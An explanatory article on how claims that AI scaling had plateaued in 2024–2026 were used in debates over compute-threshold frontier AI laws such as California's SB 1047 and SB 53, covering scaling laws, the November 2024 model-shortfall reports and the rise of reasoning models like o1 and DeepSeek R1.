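# Claims that AI scaling had plateaued, used as arguments against regulation, 2024 to 2026

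## Scaling laws, compute thresholds and the rules in dispute

Between 2023 and 2026, governments in the United States and Europe wrote the first legal duties aimed at the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these frontier AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Lawmakers chose that threshold because, for several years, models trained with more computation had been more capable. From mid-2024, news reports and some researchers suggested that this relationship was weakening. Opponents of the rules argued that if AI had stopped improving, or was improving for reasons other than more training computation, the rules looked premature or badly aimed.

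A plateau claim is a claim that AI capabilities, or the gains from the main stage of training, have stopped growing or slowed sharply. Many people who made such claims had no view on regulation. The meaning of a plateau claim depends on how much improvement people had reason to expect from more training, which researchers had quantified by 2020.

### How loss falls with scale

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Researchers compute it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then averaging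 over all the tokens. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how this loss changes with size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law with the number of parameters, the amount of data and compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The trends held over many orders of magnitude and showed no sign of bending at the top of the range, though the researchers noted that loss must eventually flatten out before reaching zero.

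The exponent for compute was about -0.05, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

Two years later a team at DeepMind revised the recipe. Kaplan's group had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models: with ten times the budget, a model should grow 5.5 times and its training data only 1.8 times. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and far less data, on a wide range of tests and with the same compute budget.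 Their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the predicted pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word in human writing is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

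With Chinchilla's own figures, the parameter penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.16, which bring the total loss to about 1.94 when added to the floor E of 1.69. Ten times the compute, split evenly between a larger model and more data, lowers the total to about 1.86. That is a fall of less than 4% in total loss but nearly 30% in the part that training can remove, so a writer can make scaling look weak or strong by choosing which percentage to report. Because of the floor, no amount of compute would halve Chinchilla's loss under this formula, whereas Kaplan's simpler law has no floor.

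The fitted numbers also call for some caution. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data to fit the formula again. Hoffmann's team had seen a slight curve where a pure power law would give a straight line, and left it for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described the original runs well, but that its predictions got worse the further they reached beyond the compute used for the fit. The largest budget in one of the Hoffmann team's main experiments was 3 × 10^21 operations. Several of the legal thresholds below are set at 10^26, more than 30,000 times higher, so judging that a new model has fallen short of the scaling law requires a long extrapolation.

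### What "diminishing returns" can mean

From the start, these laws implied that improving accuracy would require steep increases in compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defined accuracy as one divided by the loss. By that measure, the compute required under Kaplan's law grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Ord argued that the well-known charts obscure this because both axes are logarithmic and the cropping makes every line run from one corner to the other.

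GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. By Kaplan's exponent, an increase of that size cuts loss by about 19%. Users still saw large improvements. Ord called the result "poor but predictable scaling" and argued that progress had been impressive per year, though unimpressive per unit of resources. Companies had been quadrupling their training compute each year, while better algorithms annually cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Companies could afford to keep spending, and the possible benefits seemed worth it. Ord drew no conclusion about regulation from this.

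Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, had made a similar point to policymakers using dollar figures. Raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A budget of $1 billion would apparently raise it to only 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. The record at the time was already higher than that, because users had found better ways of applying existing models.

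A scaling law can show "diminishing returns" while working exactly as expected, because each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last, at the rate the formula gives. These predicted diminishing returns are compatible with steady progress for as long as developers can keep multiplying their compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, Kaplan's exponent implies that loss falls by about 7% a year. Predicted diminishing returns lead to a halt only when the money, chips, power or data run out.

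Diminishing returns are different from a shortfall against the scaling law. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drew this distinction in November 2024, in comments under *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, an Econlib post by the economist Scott Sumner. Sumner had reasoned that someone who reads 100 good economics textbooks does not learn ten times as much as someone who reads ten, and he took recent reports of disappointing models as support. Gwern replied that people in the field should already have known this: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." To Gwern, the news would be a model that did worse than the known power laws predict. Gwern's own note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, defines the phrase the same way.

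The reports of that month did not show whether this had happened. Gwern listed several possibilities, including that a training run might have failed or that a model might have trained normally and still learned less than it should. The new models may also not have used enough compute. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and if the latest increase was only tenfold, modest gains would be expected under the scaling law. Telling these cases apart requires the model's loss and training compute, and outsiders saw few such figures for the largest models before 2026.

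The phrase can also mean that loss keeps falling as predicted but the model gets no better at anything people want from it. Loss measures text prediction, which is only loosely linked to useful abilities. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, pointed out that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though in certain cases further scaling restored the usual pattern. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly, partly because many tests give credit only for an exactly right answer. Gwern's list included two versions of this problem, one in which benchmark scores stagnate and one in which they rise but users are unimpressed. But CSET warned that a fairly small improvement in performance might also be enough to unlock a valuable or risky ability.

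All of this concerns pretraining, but developers can also improve a model through later training or by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Returns to pretraining could fall off in any of these senses while the best available systems kept improving. A legislator can infer little about danger from a disappointing pretraining run without knowing in which sense it fell short and whether other methods made up the difference.

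### Why lawmakers counted operations

A statute that covers only the most capable models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the case for using training compute. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before training starts. Cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. Compute is also hard to manipulate, since a company that cuts it to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, whereas it could fairly easily adjust a score on a particular benchmark. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives much the same reasons.

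Cost mattered too. Heim and Koessler roughly estimated that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Most universities and small companies would therefore fall below the threshold. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, one of the state's two frontier bills, similarly describes the covered companies as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their most advanced models.

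Heim and Koessler called compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, and each of those links is imperfect. They proposed using it as an initial filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, with safeguards then chosen based on testing. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much. They conceded that a threshold would become less useful if pretraining came to matter less to a model's final capabilities, a change they expected to be gradual.

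Others doubted there was much time. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every major frontier regulation, in force or in draft, rested on the assumption that new capabilities came mainly from pretraining scale, just as that assumption was coming into doubt. Caputo wanted regulators to redesign the rules around transparency and other bottlenecks rather than give up. The policy writer Dean Ball was more critical of compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Ball accepted the American threshold as a plausible first draft meant to get a few companies talking to the government, but expected thresholds to be ineffective in any law that imposed real costs on developers.

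The main rules in the dispute were these. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute.

| Rule | Date | Compute threshold | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 (entry into force) | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
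| California SB 1047 | 2024 session | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute cost | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The duties that these thresholds trigger differ considerably. The executive order required developers to notify the government of large training runs, report how they protected their models from theft and share the results of safety tests. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

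State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills. SB 1047 combined the compute threshold with a cost test, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. After the veto, Wiener stepped back from direct mandates on how companies operate and relied on disclosure and reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 drops the cost test and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had advised against this. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the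 frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

New York's law moved in the same direction between its passage and its final form. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which lawmakers passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have covered smaller models below the compute threshold if they were trained on a frontier model's output, a technique known as knowledge distillation, and their own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text from the New York State Legislature drops distillation from the definition of a frontier model and follows California on the 10^26 threshold, the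 $500 million revenue test and the counting of later training. The law now relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Four arguments from a plateau

Critics of these rules based four arguments on claims of a plateau and on doubts about the tests used to show progress. The timing argument is that progress has slowed, so dangerous systems are far off and rules can wait. The targeting argument is that scale no longer determines capability, so rules triggered by training compute catch the wrong models. The convergence argument is that because leading models are getting closer in performance, no developer will gain dangerous dominance and competition is protection enough. The measurement argument is that benchmarks, the standard tests on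 which developers report their models' scores, are unreliable, so reported progress is no basis for law.

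## 2024: the California bill and the reports of disappointing models

The California Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, and much of the technology industry spent the next four months trying to stop it. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to requirements that developers of covered models write a safety and security protocol, retain an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. It also objected to letting the state's attorney general seek penalties of 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

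The firm was among the bill's most vocal critics, and it assumed in its argument about thresholds that scaling would continue. Training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, so the firm expected the number of covered models to at least triple within the year and the law to reach many startups soon after. It compared the bill to American export controls from the 1990s, which were written for supercomputers but would cover a modern smartphone. Anjney Midha, a general partner at the firm, had made a related argument in June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). Midha argued that algorithms were improving and computing was getting cheaper, so models that used far less than 10^26 operations would soon match a 10^26 model of the day. Midha concluded that the threshold would come to cover small developers, and called the safety concerns behind the bill "largely science fiction".

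That conclusion does not follow from better algorithms, because a model that reaches today's frontier with less compute stays under the threshold. Cheaper computing could bring small developers under the bill, but only if they also met its $100 million cost test, which was already above Heim and Koessler's rough estimate for a run of 10^26 operations. Andreessen Horowitz replied that a new state agency could change the definition from 2027, and that modified copies of a covered model would be covered whatever they cost. Those were fair complaints about the drafting, but the firm miscounted the models that already qualified. It counted three that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but in the bill that figure applied to compute spent fine-tuning a covered model, and developers had trained these three from scratch.

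Most other objections had nothing to do with the pace of progress. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) argued that it was not always possible to say what a training run costs, and that a company above the threshold would stay regulated "in perpetuity". Opponents told TIME that the bill would stifle innovation, harm open-source development and hand the lead to China. TIME listed Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose startup had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the vocal opponents. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress and Nancy Pelosi sided with Li. The eight asked Governor Newsom for a veto, and Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". A letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, objected that the bill addressed hypothetical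 risks rather than demonstrable ones, an argument that does not depend on how quickly models were improving.

Two opponents came closer to claiming a plateau. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited academic research that concluded that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so "pose no existential threat". This was the campaign's clearest appeal to a limit on what models can do. The argument answered only part of the case for the bill, because a model that cannot learn on its own may still help a person attack a computer network, and a developer can train the next model to do more.

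LeCun's doubts concerned the whole method. In February 2024 he said that a cat remembers, plans and reasons better than the largest language models, and thought AI would probably take more than ten years, perhaps up to 20, to surpass human intelligence. Both remarks appear in *Compounding Intelligence* (Qureshi 2024), a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In June he asked whether SB 1047 would mean the end of California's technology industry (The Nation 2024). In September the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton endorsed a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, and LeCun objected publicly. According to VentureBeat, LeCun had consistently held that fears of an existential threat were premature. Of the bill's prominent critics, he came nearest to the timing argument, but he was describing a limit that language models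 would eventually reach, which did not require progress to have slowed by 2024.

*AI scaling myths*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the fullest case that scaling might soon run out. It was published on 27 June 2024 in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, and took no position on the bill. They wrote that scaling laws predict only how well a model guesses the next word, and that no law ensures that models will keep gaining the new abilities users care about. Developers, they argued, had already used the readily available text. Transcribing all of YouTube would add less than the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had used for its Llama 3 models, even before anyone removed duplicates and poor material. Customers also wanted cheaper models, so developers were competing to make them smaller.

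Narayanan and Kapoor thought there might be "a couple of orders of magnitude" of scaling left, or none, and that a trend can flatten without warning. Processor clock speeds, for example, stopped rising in the 2000s because manufacturers decided that further increases were not worth the cost. The pair also expected training compute to keep growing for the time being, since a small model needs longer training to match a large one. For a regulator who counts training operations, that forecast mattered more than the shrinking size of models.

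### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Dean Ball had made the targeting argument that spring in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argued that banking law can use a bank's size as a trigger because banks generally want to grow, whereas AI developers want to use less compute because it is a cost. If regulators kept raising the threshold to follow the frontier, smaller firms would soon reach the same capabilities without oversight. If they left it at 10^26, cheaper hardware would eventually push much of the industry over it. Ball was willing to keep reporting requirements at the frontier but wanted no other rule to depend on compute.

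The most detailed version of the argument appeared on 8 July, during the debate over the California bill. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere. Cohere turned the essay into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

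Hooker first argued that the link between model size and performance was weakening. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beat Falcon with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among models under 13 billion parameters had risen from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credited cleaner data and better training methods such as distillation. Other gains came after training, when developers gave a model search tools or let it produce several answers and keep the best, and a count of training operations reflects almost none of those gains.

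The next objection was that nobody could say where a threshold belonged. Scaling laws had held only for pretraining loss, and researchers had often fitted them to fewer than 100 models. Particular abilities improved much less regularly with scale. Lawmakers had never explained why they chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and no model then in use met the American threshold of 10^26. The 2023 executive order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Hooker doubted that this marked a rise in danger. One such model exceeded it sixfold but did not appear to pose much more risk than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set.

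Hooker also noted that the rules did not specify how to apply the count to a model that routes each query to a few of its many parts, or to a product that chains several models together. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts every year to catch roughly the top 5% to 10% of models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that governments worry about.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the most striking comparisons are of parameter counts, while the laws' thresholds are set in operations. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 20 times as much training compute as the original Llama of similar size, so part of its strength came from the additional compute, which a compute threshold does measure. Cohere also had a stake in the argument, since it sold relatively small models and two of Hooker's examples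 came from its own teams. Under the moving threshold, developers would not know before training whether a model would fall in the top tier, though advance notice was one of the main reasons for counting compute.

Hooker did not claim that AI had plateaued. The essay describes small models as rapidly becoming more capable and riskier, and Hooker worries that dangerous ones will escape scrutiny. Taken at face value, this argument supports covering more models than SB 1047 would have.

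Defenders of compute thresholds answered that the question was where a dangerous ability would appear first. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* conceded that small models sometimes beat large ones, but noted that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Both sides could be right if a new ability appears first in the most expensive model and in cheaper ones a year or two later. A compute threshold would then give the government early warning but do little to contain the ability's spread.

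How much that matters depends on what the law requires of a covered developer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) replied to Hooker by distinguishing procedural rules from restrictions on deployment. A badly placed threshold does little harm if it only obliges a developer to register a model. Restrictions on deployment need careful cost-benefit analysis, although compute and cost "may be the only tenable proxy" until governments can evaluate models well themselves. SB 1047 fell between the two. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2024) defended it as a "bare minimum" that relied on companies' own risk assessments. But it also required reasonable assurance that a model would not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm, and backed that requirement with penalties. Hooker's objections are stronger against those provisions than against a duty to report.

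### The veto, and an opponent who expected scaling to continue

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September on the basis of the targeting argument. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. His premise, like Hooker's, was that danger might come from more places than the bill covered. He did not cite the timing argument, and he expressly agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

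Nabeel Qureshi's Mercatus study of July 2024 shows that opposition to restrictions did not depend on doubts about scaling. Qureshi expected AI to keep improving at a fairly predictable pace. The compute available for AI was doubling every nine to ten months, and better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train, and Qureshi found it plausible to imagine training runs costing $1 billion, $100 billion or even $1 trillion. Qureshi advised readers to prepare for superhuman AI by the end of the decade, "even if the chances are low".

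Qureshi concluded from this that attempts to curb AI development would be "futile". In Qureshi's view, chips would keep getting faster and open models better whatever a government did, until a university laboratory could train a human-level system, and an American slowdown would only leave the country less prepared than its rivals. Rapid progress was also used as an argument against mandatory testing, because with more capable models arriving every few months, any test written into law would soon be out of date.

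The futility argument proves less than Qureshi wanted. If anyone will eventually be able to build such systems cheaply, government has the most influence over how they first appear while only a few companies can build them. Qureshi partly accepted this. Because AI might begin to improve itself, the study calls disclosure rules for large training runs and identity checks on data-center customers "eminently reasonable". Qureshi, an optimist about scaling, thus opposed onerous rules but accepted reporting above a size threshold. Ball had reached much the same position starting from the conclusion that thresholds do not work.

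### The reports of November 2024

Six weeks after the veto, three news organizations reported within five days that the largest new models were falling short. The first report, published by the technology news site The Information on 9 November, was about Orion, an OpenAI model in development. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship, released a year earlier. The finished model outperformed its predecessors, but some OpenAI employees who had used or tested it said the improvement was far smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. According to one employee, Orion was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding. Employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of good new text. Developers had partly filled the gap with AI-generated text, which made the new model resemble the old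 ones. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reproduces the main passages of The Information's report.

Reuters followed on Monday with a report in which three unnamed people familiar with private matters described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to outdo GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that the age of scaling had given way to an "age of wonder and discovery".

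On Wednesday Bloomberg reported setbacks at three companies. As summarized in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, OpenAI's engineers had expected more from Orion, a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini was "not living up to internal expectations", and the release of Anthropic's largest new model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had slipped. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds, citing anonymous insiders, that Opus had not performed as well as the company expected given its size and cost. The same day, The Information reported that Gemini was improving more slowly than it had the previous year.

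The founders of Andreessen Horowitz were saying similar things publicly. On a podcast, Marc Andreessen said that the leading models seemed to be hitting the "same ceiling" on capabilities. Ben Horowitz said that companies were adding graphics processors at the same rate as before without getting the "intelligence improvements". *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024), published in TIME, also quoted that phrase. Three months earlier, their firm had cited the rapid growth of training compute as a reason to reject SB 1047. The two positions are compatible, since compute can grow quickly while each addition achieves less, but they have different implications for policy. In its August letter, the firm warned that the thresholds would soon cover too many developers, whereas the November remarks suggest that models above a threshold may not be especially capable.

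Sutskever went further in December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, saying that pretraining in its current form would end because computing power was growing and the supply of data was not: "we have but one internet." The best-known estimate of that supply came from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Qureshi's study quotes an early version, in which developers were within a factor of ten of exhausting high-quality text and would probably do so between 2023 and 2027. That version put the stock at about 9 trillion words, growing by 4% to 5% a year. By June 2024, Villalobos's group had revised its figures and expected developers to use up the available public text between 2026 and 2032.

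A data shortage of this kind is a sound reason to expect trouble for pretraining, because in the formula from Hoffmann's team, making the model larger does not reduce the penalty for limited data. But the shortage does not establish when a halt would come. Qureshi thought that recordings, private documents and other untapped sources might yield ten or even 100 times more useful data, though with serious legal and privacy obstacles. Machine-generated text could stretch the supply, but Qureshi doubted that it alone would carry models beyond the GPT-5 generation to superhuman ability. Sutskever also expected progress to continue after pretraining ended. In the same talk, he predicted systems that would reason, behave less predictably and eventually become superintelligent.

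### What kind of shortfall

None of the reports gave a model's pretraining loss or training compute. Their sources compared the new models with what staff had hoped for, with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or with the previous year's rate of improvement. These comparisons are evidence of how the models seemed to the people who built and tested them.

The expectations may have been too high. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, told Booth that people he had talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected a model able to write a PhD thesis. GPT-4 had used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and arrived 33 months after it. Another hundredfold increase would take up to a million graphics processors, when the largest known cluster had 100,000. Gwern raised the possibility that the new models had used only around ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If so, Kaplan's exponent implies that loss fell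 about half as much as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The claim about Claude 3.5 Opus comes closest to describing a real shortfall, because it compares the model's performance with what its size and cost should have produced. It is still an anonymous judgment about performance in general. Sutskever's statement to Reuters was stronger and on the record, but he gave no figures.

The reports are therefore good evidence that several large models had disappointed their developers. They fit the diminishing returns that scaling laws predict, but they do not show whether any of the models did worse than predicted.

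The companies mostly denied that anything had changed. Altman posted "There is no wall" after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had warned of one since 2022, declared that his prediction had come true. An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling paper, said on stage in San Francisco that month that he saw no barrier and expected better models "every some number of months", according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. At the same event Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said that pretraining had hit a wall but progress in AI had not. OpenAI's o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, had just given some support to his claim that progress was continuing.

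Nearly everyone quoted had money at stake. Amodei said that Anthropic would have "failed deeply as a company" if it could not produce better models. Sutskever's startup had much less funding than its rivals and stood to gain if scale stopped mattering. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published on 18 December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor advised journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to insiders' predictions, because the industry had replaced one confident story with its opposite within weeks, on very little new information.

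The three also thought it premature to declare scaling dead. They accepted that several laboratories had trained larger models and not released them, but said the reason could be a technical failure during a run spread over several data centers, or a model that was only slightly better than GPT-4 and needed months of further tuning. They believed "scaling as usual" had ended with GPT-4, once developers had used most of the available text, and that nobody could know whether new sources such as video would help until somebody tried them. They saw plenty of room for rapid gains from inference compute, particularly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can often check an answer, but expected little benefit for tasks such as translation.

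### Who drew conclusions about regulation

Lovely had predicted in June that if progress stalled, one consequence would be "less appetite for regulation". Booth left open whether a perceived slowdown would push safety off the agenda, and pointed out that much American policy, including the executive order's reporting rule and the restrictions on chip exports to China, assumed that systems would keep getting larger. Both were forecasting how others might react, and neither argued for looser rules.

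The people who made the plateau claims said little about law when making them. Sutskever was talking about research strategy. Andreessen and Horowitz were talking about the return on hardware, although their firm had fought SB 1047 on other grounds all summer. Amodei did discuss regulation at the San Francisco event, but he denied that progress was slowing and supported narrowly targeted rules on biological, cyber, nuclear and autonomy risks.

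Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor connected scaling to regulation in a single clause. They wrote that one benefit of model scaling ending would be that rules based on "arbitrary training compute thresholds" would become "even harder to defend". This is the targeting argument, and it depends on an outcome that they said nobody could yet confirm. They did not suggest that weaker scaling made AI safe to leave unregulated.

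The most explicit policy response came from advocates of regulation. On 20 November, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for AI safety laws, addressed the reports one at a time in *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024). The Center argued that outsiders could not tell whether Orion had underperformed, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute the model used, and that the same was true of Gemini. It also argued that a researcher's remark that models might become too expensive to build was about investors' patience, not whether more compute still worked. The Center challenged Sutskever to publish any data that showed a change in the scaling laws.

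It then argued that if the reports were right, superintelligent machines would arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, a matter of "delay, not cancellation". It said that the country was not ready for them, so Congress should use the extra years to fund safety research and pass legislation.

The first half of this reply is strong, because the reports' main weakness was their lack of compute figures. The dates in the second half are much less well supported. The Center did not show how it calculated the mid-2030s date, and it assumed that developers would scale up by another factor of 10,000 and get improvements at the old rate, which the reports had put in doubt. Its argument about timing does not depend on those dates, however. A delay is a reason to postpone legislation only if lawmakers will learn enough in the meantime to write better rules and can still act before dangerous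 systems appear. SB 1047's critics could fairly say that a threshold chosen in 2024 might be a poor fit for the models of 2034. The Center could answer that safety research and setting up new public institutions take years, and that there might be little warning. Scott Singer, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Booth that a few months were probably too short a period to judge by: "You could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains."

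## Reasoning models and the dispute over compute thresholds, late 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. It was the company's first reasoning model, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think about each question, and that the limits on scaling this method differed substantially from those on pretraining. If so, capabilities could keep rising even if pretraining had stalled, and lawmakers who had tied their rules to training compute might have chosen the wrong measure.

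### How developers make a reasoning model

OpenAI said little about its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in January 2025, when it released a reasoning model called R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company first trained a simpler experimental version, R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. At each training step, the model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming and wrote 16 answers to each, giving its reasoning before its final answer. A program then scored the answers by fixed rules, and nobody graded the reasoning. For mathematics problems, the program compared the final answer with the known solution, and for programming problems, it ran the code against test cases.

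The training algorithm compares each answer with the others to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here A_i is the "advantage" of answer i, r_i is its score, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the 16 scores. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers are right and score 1, and the other twelve are wrong and score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

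The team repeated this for 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although the scoring rules did not reward length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. Because R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, the team began R1's training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They later added training on writing and other general tasks.

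Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, so a hard question can take many times the inference compute of a short reply. A developer can use still more compute by generating many answers and choosing among them. OpenAI tried this with o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked the answers from 1,000 attempts.

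### The first results

Both companies reported large gains. The table compares their models with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), one attempt | 12% | 74% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), one attempt | 51% | 77% | 72% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 89th percentile | 96th percentile |

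OpenAI reported the figures for GPT-4o and o1, and DeepSeek reported those for R1. Each company ran its own tests, so the small differences between o1 and R1 mean little.

o1 did much less well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* called its scores there "only modest". Three months later o3, its successor, did far better. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the best result from OpenAI's GPT series had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%. A preview of o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. With 172 times the compute it scored 87.5%, at about $4,560 per puzzle, when a person could be hired for about $5.

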